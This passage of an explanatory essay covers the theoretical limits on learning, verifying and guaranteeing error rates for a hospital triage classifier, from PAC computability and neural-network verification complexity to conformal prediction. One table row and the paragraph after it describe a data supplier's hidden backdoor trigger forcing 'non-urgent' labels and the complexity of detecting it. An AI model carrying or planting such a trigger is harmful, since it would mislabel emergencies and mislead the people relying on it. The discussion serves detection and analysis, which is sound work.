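Suppose a program could learn this class and always returned a rule from it. We could then find out whether program *i* stops by giving the learner a training set in which every patient has record 2*i* and is urgent. If the set is large enough, the learner has to return rule *i*, because every other rule is wrong about all these patients. Applying that rule to record 2*i* + 1 shows whether program *i* stops. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such learner exists.

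The difficulty disappears if the learner may return rules from outside the class. Every rule in the class labels at most two records urgent, and a program can easily learn the larger class of all rules that do so. The larger class has a slightly higher VC dimension, so the learner may need more data.

Enlarging the class does not always help. Agarwal and colleagues suggested another example, in which rule *s* labels record *x* urgent if program *x* stops within *s* steps when given its own number. A larger *s* can only add urgent records, so if one rule labels only the first of two records urgent, no other rule can label only the second urgent. The VC dimension is therefore 1 again. A program can also list all the rules, but Sterkenburg proved that no program can learn the class, even one allowed to return any computable rule.

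The proof assumes that such a learner exists and uses the no-free-lunch argument. For some large *n*, a program *B* can take any *n* records and try the learner on each labelling of them in turn until it finds one on which the learner does badly. No rule in the class gives that labelling, because the learner would otherwise do well on it.

Next, the recursion theorem of computability theory lets us write *n* programs that use their own numbers and each other's. Each program runs *B* on the *n* numbers, then stops if *B* labels that program's number urgent and runs forever otherwise. After enough steps, every program that will stop has stopped. So for a large enough *s*, rule *s* gives exactly *B*'s labelling, which is impossible because no rule in the class does.

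If some rule always fitted the data perfectly, a program could learn the class by going through the list of rules and returning the first with no training errors. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025), in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, note that this works for every PAC learnable two-label class whose rules a program can list. But when no rule fits, as with overlapping diagnoses, the search never ends. The learner would have to stop and return the best rule found so far, without knowing whether a better one comes later.

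Sterkenburg also identified which classes have a learning program that returns only rules from the class and comes with a program for calculating how many training cases are needed. These are the classes that have a finite VC dimension and a program that finds a rule with the fewest training errors. Such a learner can be used to find that rule. A program can treat the *n* training cases as the whole population, run the learner on every possible sample of the required size from them, and keep the rule with the fewest errors on the *n* cases. Error rates on *n* cases are multiples of 1/*n*, so a learner guaranteed to come within less than 1/*n* of the lowest error rate must return a best rule on at least one of the samples.

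If it may return any computable rule, a program can learn a class of rules exactly when the class has a finite "effective VC dimension". This is the smallest *k* for which some program can take any *k* + 1 records and find a labelling that no rule in the class gives. An ordinary VC dimension of *k* ensures only that such a labelling exists. Gourdeau and colleagues credit the effective-dimension result to Sterkenburg and to Delle Rose and colleagues (2023).

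Many hospitals sort patients into five levels of urgency instead of two. Gourdeau and colleagues extended the result to any finite number of labels, using a computable version of the Natarajan dimension. Suppose two doctors disagree on the label for each of *k* + 1 patients. If the computable Natarajan dimension is *k* or less, a program can always pick one doctor's label for each patient so that no rule in the class gives that combination. With finitely many labels, a finite dimension is necessary and sufficient for a learning program to exist. With infinitely many, it is still necessary, but Gourdeau and colleagues do not show that it is sufficient.

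The table compares three of the questions about computable classes. Sterkenburg proved that the last is Σ₃-complete, one level above PAC learnability.

| Question | Answers that a program can always confirm | Answers that a device solving the halting problem could always confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Is the VC dimension at least 1,000? | "Yes" | "Yes" and "no" |
| Is the class PAC learnable? | Neither | "Yes" |
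| Does it have a learning program that returns only rules from the class, with a computable number of training cases? | Neither | Neither |

### Learning any rule that a program can compute

A developer may not want to commit to one class of rules. *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* (Soloveichik, 2008) considers a learner that has to succeed whenever some program labels every record correctly. The class of all rules that a program can compute has infinite VC dimension, so no fixed number of records is enough for every correct rule and every population. The learner therefore has to decide when it has seen enough records.

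Soloveichik's learner goes through a list of all programs. To achieve an error rate below ε with a confidence level of 1 − δ, program number *i* has to label the following number of cases correctly:

$$m(i)=\left\lceil\frac{2\ln i+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(\pi^2/6)}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil .$$

For an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the requirement is 350 cases for program 1, 1,731 for program 1,000 and 3,113 for program 1,000,000. It rises because later programs have more competitors that could pass by luck. The probability that a bad program *i* passes shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*², so the total for all programs stays below δ.

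The learner runs the programs in parallel, giving each one more and more steps, because some never return a label and would block a search that tested them one at a time. It returns the first program that passes. Since a correct program is on the list, the search always ends. The returned program may run forever on a few records, and these count as errors.

The number of cases that this learner needs depends on the population. The correct program may come early in the list but run slowly on the records of the patients who happen to arrive. The learner cannot determine whether the program will ever finish, so it moves on to later programs, which need more cases. A learner that had the answers to all halting questions could skip the programs that never finish and wait for the slow ones. For any population, it would need at most *m*(*i*) cases, where *i* is the position of the correct program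 in the list.

Soloveichik proved that no computable learner has such a bound. For every computable learner, there is a rule such that, for any number *m*, some population makes the learner request more than *m* cases with high probability. At 95% confidence and a 1% error rate, that probability can be arbitrarily close to 88%.

The proof builds the rule from a copy of the learner's code. For each *m*, the rule sets aside a block of many more than *m* records, simulates the learner on the block under every possible labelling, and adopts the labelling on which the learner is most likely to request more than *m* cases. The no-free-lunch argument shows that a learner that usually stopped after *m* cases would get too many of the remaining records wrong under some labelling. The learner must be a program so that the rule can simulate it.

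For statistical reasons, no single number of cases is enough for every correct rule and every population. If the number may depend on the correct rule but not on the population, only the requirement of computability rules it out.

A hospital that used this learner would get a valid guarantee but could not know in advance how many patients it would need. Overlapping diagnoses would also violate the assumption that some program labels every patient correctly, and the learner might then never stop. Soloveichik ignores running time and does not propose the method for practical use.

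### A learning problem that depends on the continuum hypothesis

In 2019, Shai Ben-David and colleagues described a learning problem whose solvability is independent of ZFC. In this problem, called "estimating the maximum", the learner sees random draws from a population and must choose a set with nearly the highest probability in a given family.

Suppose a thermometer with unlimited precision gives readings between 0 and 1. The population contains finitely many different readings, but nobody knows which ones or how many. After seeing some patients' readings, the learner has to name a finite set of readings that covers at least two thirds of the population. Naming only the readings it has seen is not enough, since there could be a million equally common ones.

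If the readings were whole numbers, the learner could name every number from 0 to the largest seen. After *m* patients, the chance that the next reading is larger than all of them is at most 1/(*m* + 1). This does not work for readings between 0 and 1, because infinitely many points lie below any positive reading.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that the problem is solvable if and only if, for some number *m*, two players can always win this game. Alice receives *m* + 1 points and sends *m* of them to Bob, who must reply with a finite set that contains all *m* + 1. This is a form of data compression, because Bob has to recover the missing point from the others. If the points are whole numbers, Alice can send the largest, and Bob can reply with every whole number up to it.

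The continuum hypothesis is the statement that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points between 0 and 1. If it is true, those points can be put in an unusual order, in which the points before any given point *x* can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alice and Bob agree on such an order and, for each *x*, on a numbering of the points before it.

Given any finite set of points, Alice sends the one that comes last in this order, *x*. She also sends whichever of the other points has the highest number in the numbering for *x*. Bob replies with *x* and all the points numbered up to and including that one. His set is finite and contains every point Alice received, so two points are enough, however many she started with.

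This gives a learner that needs only 24 patients. It finds the two readings that Alice would send and returns Bob's set, which contains all 24 readings. If the set for a given pair of patients covers less than two thirds of the population, the chance that it contains the other 22 readings is below (2/3)²², or about 0.013%. There are 276 pairs, so the total chance of failure is below 4%, even allowing for the case where all the readings are the same.

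The problem has no solution if there are infinitely many sizes of infinite set between the whole numbers and the points from 0 to 1. Suppose Alice and Bob had a winning strategy, and let *Y* be an infinite set of these points that is smaller than the full set. Bob's replies to messages drawn from *Y* contain no more points in total than *Y*, so some point *z* is in none of them. If Alice receives *z* along with points from *Y*, she has to send *z*, which leaves room for one fewer point from *Y*. The players therefore have a strategy for *Y* with a shorter message. Repeating this with smaller and smaller infinite sets eventually leaves Alice with no message to send. Bob would then give the same finite reply every time, which could not contain every point of an infinite set.

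Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. ZFC also doesn't settle how many sizes of infinity lie between that of the integers and that of the real numbers, so it doesn't settle whether the learning problem has a solution. As Sterkenburg notes, citing Hart (2019), solvability corresponds to a weaker statement than the continuum hypothesis.

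The main objection is that the learner here is an arbitrary function on an uncountable set, not something a computer could run. Hart proved that no winning strategy for Bob is Borel measurable, whereas any program that reads the points digit by digit would be. If Bob's strategy were measurable and three points were drawn at random between 0 and 1, his finite reply to any two of them would contain the third with probability zero. But a winning strategy has to work for every three points. Under the continuum hypothesis a winning strategy does exist, but Bob's replies are so irregular that these probabilities are undefined.

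Taylor (2019) discussed how to exclude such cases from learning theory. Gandolfi (2020) showed that the number of training cases needed can be calculated exactly if the number of different points in the population has a known limit. A real thermometer has only finitely many possible readings, so the learner can name all of them and cover every patient. Ben-David and colleagues traced the independence to defining a learner as a function instead of an algorithm.

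Agarwal and colleagues hoped that requiring computable learners would rule out independence results of this type. Sterkenburg replies that learnability can still be independent of ZFC, as Caro's class built from ZFC shows. Unlike the continuum hypothesis, though, the statement that such a class is learnable is about whole numbers. Most specialists believe that statements about whole numbers are true or false even when the axioms do not settle them, but there is much less agreement about the continuum hypothesis. Ben-David and colleagues also concluded that no quantity like the VC dimension can characterize learnability in their problem. According to Sterkenburg, this conclusion depends on a disputed philosophical position about truth in set theory.

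### Does incompleteness make diagnostic errors unavoidable?

The theorems concern whether a class of rules has a learner, not how often one rule is wrong. They therefore do not show that, because mathematics is incomplete, medical AI must always make errors that nobody can rule out or even measure. For example, the class built from a consistent formal system is learnable, but its only rule misses every emergency. The class of rules for all finite lists is not learnable, but it contains a rule that makes no errors if only finitely many records are urgent and the labels do not overlap.

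If a vendor's classifier comes from the class based on Goldbach's conjecture, a test on held-out patients still bounds its error rate, even though nobody knows whether the class is learnable. A separate question is whether a program could work out the error rate from the classifier's code alone.

Some diagnostic errors are unavoidable because diagnoses overlap, not because of incompleteness, so a stronger set of axioms would not lower the Bayes error.

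*Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms*, by Sehra, Flores and Montañez, proves a result that seems closer to the popular argument. No program can decide, for every learning algorithm and dataset, whether the algorithm will keep underfitting the data forever. In the paper, a model underfits when it has absorbed less information from the data than is needed to describe them.

The proof uses a dataset with a single case and an algorithm whose first model always answers 0. The algorithm then simulates another program. If that program stops, the algorithm switches to a model that memorizes the one case and gives every other input the opposite label. The algorithm therefore underfits forever if and only if the simulated program never stops.

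The memorizing model no longer underfits by this definition, but it could be wrong about nearly every new patient. The theorem is therefore not about error rates. It also concerns what an algorithm may produce in the future, whereas a hospital can test the model it has now. Sehra and colleagues note that their result does not rule out exact answers about particular kinds of algorithm or bounds on the probability of underfitting.

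These theorems rule out a program that could read the description of any new learning method and always report correctly whether it can succeed. Caro similarly concludes that, in practice, developers usually choose classes already known to be learnable, and that there is no general procedure for adding new ones. A regulator could not automate approval this way, but it could still require a test of each finished classifier.

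## Can a trained network's error rate be proved from its code?

No program can determine a network's error rate from its code alone, because the code fixes only the label each record receives. The error rate also depends on how often each record occurs and which labels are correct. If a hospital's classifier has an error rate of 2%, the same code would have an error rate of 98% in a population with the same records but every true label reversed.

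A program can, however, prove how a network behaves on every record in a range, including records no patient has had yet. Computer scientists call this verification.

### What verification proves

A verifier takes a network, a set of records and a condition on the network's output. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every record in the set or to find a counterexample. A verifier is sound if every answer it gives is correct, and complete if it always gives an answer.

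Suppose doctors agree that every patient with a systolic blood pressure below 80 is urgent. A verifier can check whether the network labels all such records urgent, whatever the other measurements are. If the network does, and the doctors are right, it makes no errors on these patients at any hospital. But if only one emergency in ten involves such a low blood pressure, the proof does not cover the other nine. The hospital needs patient data to find that fraction.

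Much of the research concerns robustness, which is whether small changes to a record can alter its label. According to Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, a network that gives a record $\bar x$ the label *j* is robust there if

$$d(x,\bar x)\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_i N_i(x)=j \quad\text{for every record } x,$$

where $N_i(x)$ is the network's score for label *i* and *d* measures the distance between two records. The true label does not appear in this definition. For a patient with a heart rate of 88 and a systolic blood pressure of 124, a verifier might prove that no change of up to five units in either measurement alters the label "non-urgent". If the patient is bleeding internally, the label is wrong, and the proof shows only that it would stay wrong after small changes.

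A network that labels every patient non-urgent is robust at every record but misses every emergency. A useful network cannot be robust everywhere if its inputs vary continuously, because if it labels one record urgent and another non-urgent, the label must change somewhere between them. No verifier can certify robustness for records very close to that point.

Robustness proofs are more useful when combined with labelled test cases. Suppose the hospital uses the network's code to run the verifier on 299 urgent test patients. The network labels all of them urgent, and the verifier proves that changing each reading by up to five units would not alter any label. Each patient is an independent trial that either passes or fails, so the binomial bound applies. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of urgent patients would get the right label even if each reading had been up to five units higher or lower.

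### Piecewise-linear networks

Most results concern feedforward networks of ReLU units. In a feedforward network, data pass through the layers once, from the record to the label. Each ReLU unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

For these networks, deciding whether any record in a given range produces a forbidden output is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that a program can check a suitable hint for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) summarizes the proof. The hint states which units are on, meaning that their sums are positive. With the on/off states fixed, the network computes a linear function, and a program can determine in polynomial time whether the resulting set of linear inequalities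 has a solution. Without a hint, a program can try every combination of on/off states, so the problem is decidable, but a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The proof of NP-hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. In the 3SAT problem, the puzzle is a list of *n* clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each letter. For each clause, a few units compute

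$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1),$$

where *s* is the number of true terms in the clause. The result is 1 if any term is true and 0 otherwise. A final unit adds up the *n* results and subtracts *n* − 1, so it outputs 1 only if every clause holds. Extra units rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The network can therefore produce an output of 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and a fast verifier would solve every such puzzle quickly.

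Making the network narrow doesn't help much. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) that the problem remains NP-complete when no layer has more than four units, even if the hospital specifies only a range for each input and output. Verification takes polynomial time with one unit per layer, and its complexity with two is an open question.

Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a more general reason why such questions are decidable. Everything a ReLU network does can be described by a formula about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication by known constants and comparisons, and the formula's length grows only in proportion to the network's size. By a 1985 theorem of Eduardo Sontag, the way a question alternates between "there is" and "for every" then determines how difficult it is.

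Gödel's first incompleteness theorem does not apply to this system of formulas, because the system cannot express enough whole-number arithmetic. Rice's theorem does not apply either, because it concerns methods that must work for all programs, and feedforward networks are a much more limited family, each of which always stops after a fixed number of steps. One method can therefore settle any of these questions for every ReLU network, if it has enough time.

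The table shows how the difficulty depends on the question.

| Question about a ReLU network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does any record in a given range get the label "non-urgent"? | NP-complete |
| Does every record in the range get the label "urgent"? | coNP-complete |
| Do two versions of the network give the same output for every record? | coNP-complete |
| Does a lower oxygen reading always leave the urgency score at least as high? | coNP-complete |
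| Is there a hidden trigger that makes every record "non-urgent"? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Could small errors in the stored weights cause a forbidden output? | ∃ℝ-complete |

The coNP-complete problems are like the NP-complete ones, except that "no" is the answer that can be checked quickly with a hint. The hidden trigger is a backdoor that a supplier of the training data might have planted. For example, a pair of values in two minor fields could force the label "non-urgent" whatever the rest of the record contains. Wurm proves that searching for a trigger among finitely many possible values is one level harder than checking robustness. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a polynomial number of robustness checks cannot replace the search.

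The question about stored weights is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even for networks without ReLU units, for which the standard verification problems take only polynomial time. When the weights are unknown, the formula multiplies unknowns together. The problem is still decidable, because Tarski's method for the real numbers covers multiplication.

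A trained network may be easier to verify than these worst cases, but the difficulty does not depend on finely tuned weights. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian that even when random noise slightly changes every weight, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average unless randomized programs can solve all NP problems quickly.

Practical verifiers avoid most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations by first calculating a range for each unit's sum. If the range shows that the sum has the same sign for every record in question, the unit is either always on or always off. The verifier splits the problem into two cases only for the remaining units. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers can check robustness in networks with more than a million units, but that networks with more than a few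 million remain a challenge. A network that reads only vital signs could be far smaller.

### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use a smooth function instead of the ReLU, such as the sigmoid, σ(*x*) = *e*ˣ/(1 + *e*ˣ). Questions about these networks involve the exponential function as well as addition and multiplication. Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers remains decidable when exponentiation is added, and the problem has been open since the 1950s.

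*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that a program can verify all networks of a certain kind if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. These networks may contain ReLUs, sigmoids, tanh, and a rarer function called NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(*x*) + 1).

One direction is straightforward, because exponentials can define all these functions. For the other, Isac and colleagues show that the functions can together define logarithms. For *x* between 0 and 1,

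$$\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\ln(1+x)=\ln x .$$

Since ln(*ab*) = ln *a* + ln *b*, questions about a network can then express multiplication too, and enough about exponentials that answering them would settle Tarski's problem. This argument requires NLReLU. For networks with only ReLUs and sigmoids, a program for Tarski's problem would provide a verifier, but a verifier might exist even if no such program does.

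The difficulty largely disappears if the verifier may give either answer when an output is extremely close to the forbidden range. With this tolerance, Bournez and colleagues prove that verification is NP-complete for the common smooth functions, even with at most six units per layer. A hospital could accept the tolerance because it can make it much smaller than any difference that matters in its urgency scores.

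### Rounding in real computers

The proofs so far treat measurements and weights as exact numbers, but computers store each one in a fixed number of bits. Verification is therefore decidable for any feedforward network, because a program could in principle run the network on every possible record. Ten measurements of 32 bits each give 2³²⁰ possible records, which is too many to run in practice.

Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-complete with rounding, since the network built from a logic puzzle needs only very simple weights. They also correct a misreading of a 2021 paper by Thomas Henzinger and colleagues. That paper proved that verification with low-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, a level of difficulty thought to be well above NP. People often cite it as showing that the problem is PSPACE-complete, but it proved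 only hardness, and only under two conditions. The question must be able to refer to individual bits, and the number format must be a separate part of the input, so that a short instruction can demand numbers with a million bits.

A more practical problem is that many verifiers analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in double-precision arithmetic but 0 in single precision. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such differences to find inputs that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims.

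Rounding can also break properties that look obvious. The function *x*/(1 + |*x*|), called SoftSign, never decreases as *x* rises. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic, raising *x* from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the computed value from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. Even if a hospital has a proof that a lower oxygen reading never lowers the urgency score, the installed software could still lower the score slightly.

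One solution is to verify the software itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. On average, the tools returned correct verdicts on 11% of the problems and wrong ones on 3%. A verifier for networks can instead allow for the largest possible rounding error, as Jia and Rinard recommend, but it will fail to certify some safe networks.

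### Networks applied repeatedly

Verification can become undecidable when a network's output becomes its next input. The hospital might use such a network to monitor waiting patients, representing each patient's condition as a few numbers that the network updates every minute. Verification would then mean determining whether any starting condition in a given range can ever lead to a forbidden one.

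Bournez and colleagues prove that the answer depends on how the number of updates is limited, even for ReLU networks with at most four units per layer. If the problem's size counts every update up to the limit, verification is NP-complete. If the limit is written as an ordinary number, a few digits can stand for an enormous number of updates. Verification is then NEXP-complete, so no program can solve every instance in polynomial time. If there is no limit, verification is undecidable.

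The proof builds a network that imitates any given computer program. The program's memory is a string of 0s and 1s, which the network stores as a number in base 4, using the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. For example, 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. A number that begins with the digit 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that begins with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets ReLU units read the first digit, although they can compute only continuous functions. To move to the next digit, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit it has read.

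A verifier must also cover starting numbers that contain other digits and so do not represent any memory. One of the network's four numbers is a flag that becomes positive when the network reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero. The forbidden range includes only states where the flag is zero, so the network can reach it exactly when the program it imitates stops. A verifier would therefore solve the halting problem.

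This requires exact arithmetic, because each multiplication by 4 also multiplies any rounding error by 4. An ordinary 64-bit number holds only about 26 of these digits. Four such numbers have at most 2²⁵⁶ combinations of values, so on a real computer the network must eventually repeat an earlier state, which makes the question decidable. If a monitor makes one update a minute for an hour, a verifier can treat the 60 updates as one deep feedforward network.

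### Calculating the error rate exactly

Suppose the hospital did know the population. Each record is a set of 40 yes-or-no answers, all combinations are equally common, and the doctors have written a formula that gives the correct label for each one. The error rate is then the number of possible records on which the network and the formula disagree, divided by 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion).

Counting such disagreements is harder than finding one. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate a condition is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves a similar hardness result for networks whose units take only two values. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), exact counting is still #P-complete for ReLU networks with at most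 three units per layer, if the inputs come from a certain finite set. Deciding whether more than half of those inputs give an output of zero is also likely to be very hard.

An approximate answer takes much less computation. The hospital can compare the network with the formula on 15,000 random records, which gives the same one-point margin as 15,000 held-out patients, however many questions each record contains. But a sample of this size cannot distinguish a perfect network from one that errs on one record in a trillion.

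In reality, overlapping diagnoses rule out such a formula, and a hospital that had one could use it in place of the network.

### Can an AI system be accurate, trusted and as capable as a person?

One method can answer every verification question about piecewise-linear networks, but no method can do this for arbitrary programs. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) derive a broader claim about AI from this kind of limit. Their claim depends on three definitions.

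Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, on certain tasks, no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, although it may abstain. A group of people trusts it if they assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

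Their main example is a system *A* that examines programs and reports whether they stop on every input. They construct a program *G* that takes two inputs, a program *P* and a complete log of a run of *A* on *P*. *G* checks the log step by step. If the log is genuine and ends with the verdict that *P* always stops, *G* runs *P* on the same two inputs and returns something different from *P*'s output. Otherwise, *G* stops immediately.

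If *A* is accurate, *G* always stops, because checking the log takes a finite number of steps and *G* runs *P* only when *A* has correctly reported that *P* always stops.

But an accurate *A* can never report this about *G*, so it has to abstain. Suppose *A* did report it, and someone gave *G* its own code and the log of that report. *G* would have to return something different from its own output. Since this is impossible, *G* would run forever, and *A*'s report would be false.

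People who trust *A* can assume that it is accurate and use the argument to prove that *G* always stops. They can solve a problem that *A* cannot, so *A* does not have human-level reasoning. Retraining *A* to recognize *G* would not remove the limit, because the new system would have its own version of *G*.

The human advantage depends on trusting *A*. *A* could also prove that *G* always stops if *A* is accurate, but it cannot assume its own accuracy and output that *G* always stops. If the people are wrong to trust *A*, their proof fails. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on either mathematical proof or experience, so their "provably correct" answer may be only as reliable as a record of past tests. They do not claim that people reason better than machines in general, and they distinguish their theorem from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's disputed argument that Gödel's theorem shows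 human minds can do what no machine can.

The limit also applies to problems with a deadline. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that people who trust *A* can easily prove does not stop within *T* steps, but *A* must abstain on it unless *A* itself runs for nearly *T* steps. A similar theorem covers other properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever enters a harmful state, if *A* always stops and running *A* does not itself cause that behaviour.

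Panigrahy and Sharan also study a weaker requirement, which they call calibration, that allows a system some mistakes. If *A* makes random choices and reports that a program stops with probability *p* > 0, the program's actual probability of stopping must be within 0.25 of *p*. The same rule applies to reports that a program does not stop.

Their counterexample is a program that runs *A* on the program's own code many times to estimate *p*. If *p* appears to be above one half, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. There are three cases in which *p* is above zero:

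- If *p* is above one half, the program stops at most 1% of the time, but calibration requires more than 25%.
- If *p* is below one half, the program stops at least 99% of the time, but calibration allows less than 75%.
- If *p* is exactly one half, the estimation rarely finishes. The program stops at most 10% of the time, but calibration requires at least 25%.

So *p* must be zero, which means the program stops at least 99% of the time. According to the theorem, *A* always abstains on this program, but the three cases show only that *A* never reports that it stops. Under the definition, *A* could still report, up to 26% of the time, that the program does not stop.

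Even this weaker requirement is much stricter than a limit on the error rate, because it applies to each possible program, whereas an error rate is an average. If one program in a million were a version of *G*, wrong verdicts on all of them would add only 0.0001 percentage points to *A*'s error rate. If *A* abstained on them, its error rate would not rise at all.

Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that a limited system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that programs that call the AI system examining them may become plausible as systems become more general. An AI model could face a similar case when reviewing software that calls the same model, but a patient's record is a list of measurements and does not run the triage classifier. The theorem therefore does not show that the classifier must mislabel any patient or pass any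 to a doctor, and the hospital can still certify an error rate below 1% with about 300 error-free test cases.

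## Can an error rate be guaranteed for each patient or group?

A hospital can guarantee an error rate for urgent patients alone, or for each age band it names in advance, if it has enough labelled cases from every group. When records never repeat, it cannot usefully guarantee an error rate for each record without assumptions about the population. Most of these results come from research on conformal prediction, a method that makes any classifier return a set of possible labels that includes the true label at a chosen rate.

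### How conformal prediction works

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced conformal prediction in 1999. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, starts from a trained classifier that gives each record *x* a number *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1, higher for patients who seem more urgent. It also needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the training did not use. The hospital chooses an error rate α and takes three steps:

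1. Score each calibration case by how badly its true label fits the classifier's output. The score is 1 − *f*(*x*) for an urgent patient and *f*(*x*) for a non-urgent one.
2. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. If that position is beyond the end of the list, the threshold is infinite.
3. For a new patient, score both labels in the same way and return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

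Suppose there are 19 calibration cases, α is 5%, and the two largest scores are 0.44 and 0.62. The threshold is the score at position 0.95 × 20 = 19 in increasing order, which is 0.62. A new patient with *f*(*x*) = 0.30 scores 0.30 for "non-urgent" and 0.70 for "urgent", so the system returns only "non-urgent". A patient with *f*(*x*) = 0.50 gets both labels, which amounts to abstention. If α were 10%, the threshold would be 0.44 and this patient would get neither label, which counts as an error because the set omits the true label.

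The proof of the guarantee needs only exchangeability. The classifier was finished before calibration, so the 19 calibration scores and the score of the new patient's true label are 20 exchangeable numbers. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set omits the true label only if the new score is the largest of all 20, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. With *n* calibration cases, the same argument gives

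$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the true label}) \ \ge\ \frac{\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

The argument works for any classifier, but a poor one produces more sets with both labels. For a 5% error rate, the smallest useful calibration set has 19 cases. With 18, the new patient's score would be the largest more than 5% of the time, so the threshold has to be infinite and every patient gets both labels.

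The 5% is a share of all patients, not only those who get a single label. If the system returned both labels for 80% of patients, all its errors would be among the other 20%, and a quarter of those patients could get the wrong label.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 cases, there is up to a 38% chance that the hospital's actual threshold gives an error rate above 5%. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives a binomial bound much like the one for held-out tests. It implies that with 999 calibration cases and the same α, the error rate is at most about 6.2% with 95% confidence.

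### What an overall guarantee permits

Only 5% of the hospital's patients are urgent, so a system that labels every patient "non-urgent" would meet an overall guarantee of 95% accuracy. A system could also meet it while being wrong about every member of any other group that makes up 5% of arrivals.

Vovk found a smaller gap when he tested split conformal prediction on 4,601 emails. With a target of 5%, the error rate averaged 5.75% over eight random splits of the data. It was 3.64% for genuine email and 9.06% for spam.

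### Why a guarantee for each record fails

A method can predict a range for a numerical outcome, such as a future blood pressure. Lei and Wasserman proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) that when records vary continuously, these ranges would have to be infinitely long for a guarantee to hold for each record in every population.

Vovk adapted the argument to labels. Suppose a method keeps the error rate at or below α for almost every record in every population. Then, for almost every record that has zero probability of recurring, the method must include each possible label in its answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. If α is 5%, it must include "urgent" at least 95% of the time and "non-urgent" at least 95% of the time. It therefore returns both labels at least 90% of the time, even for a patient with a grazed knee.

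To see why, suppose the method omits "urgent" more than 5% of the time for some set of records. Because no single record has a positive probability, that set contains a smaller one so rare that the hospital's data almost certainly include no case from it. Now imagine an otherwise identical population in which every patient with a record in the smaller set is urgent. The hospital's data would almost certainly look the same, so the method would still omit "urgent" more than 5% of the time for these records. Each omission would now be an error, which breaks the guarantee. The same argument applies to "non-urgent".

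If a record recurs, the hospital can calibrate on patients with that record alone. In the earlier example with four possible records, 19 calibration cases of each would be enough for a 5% error rate. With a trillion equally common records, the hospital would need about 19 trillion cases. Assumptions about the population can also help. Vovk notes that useful guarantees for each record exist if outcomes follow a linear model with normally distributed noise. If the population is smooth enough, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches such a guarantee as the amount of data grows.

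Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, an error rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One solution is to lower the overall error rate to 0.5%. This works because a group that large with an error rate above 5% would by itself push the overall rate above 0.5%. For numerical outcomes and records that never repeat, they proved that no method can do much better than this solution or a randomized variant of it.

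This solution can require returning both labels for many patients. In the example with four records, assigning every patient the more common label for their record produces an error rate of 3.2%, which meets a 5% target. To reach 0.5%, the system would have to return both labels for at least 17% of patients.

### Limits on estimated probabilities

A doctor might want to know that a patient has, say, a 10% chance of being urgent, rather than get a set of labels. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studied confidence intervals for this probability. The interval must contain the true probability for at least 95% of patients on average, whatever the population.

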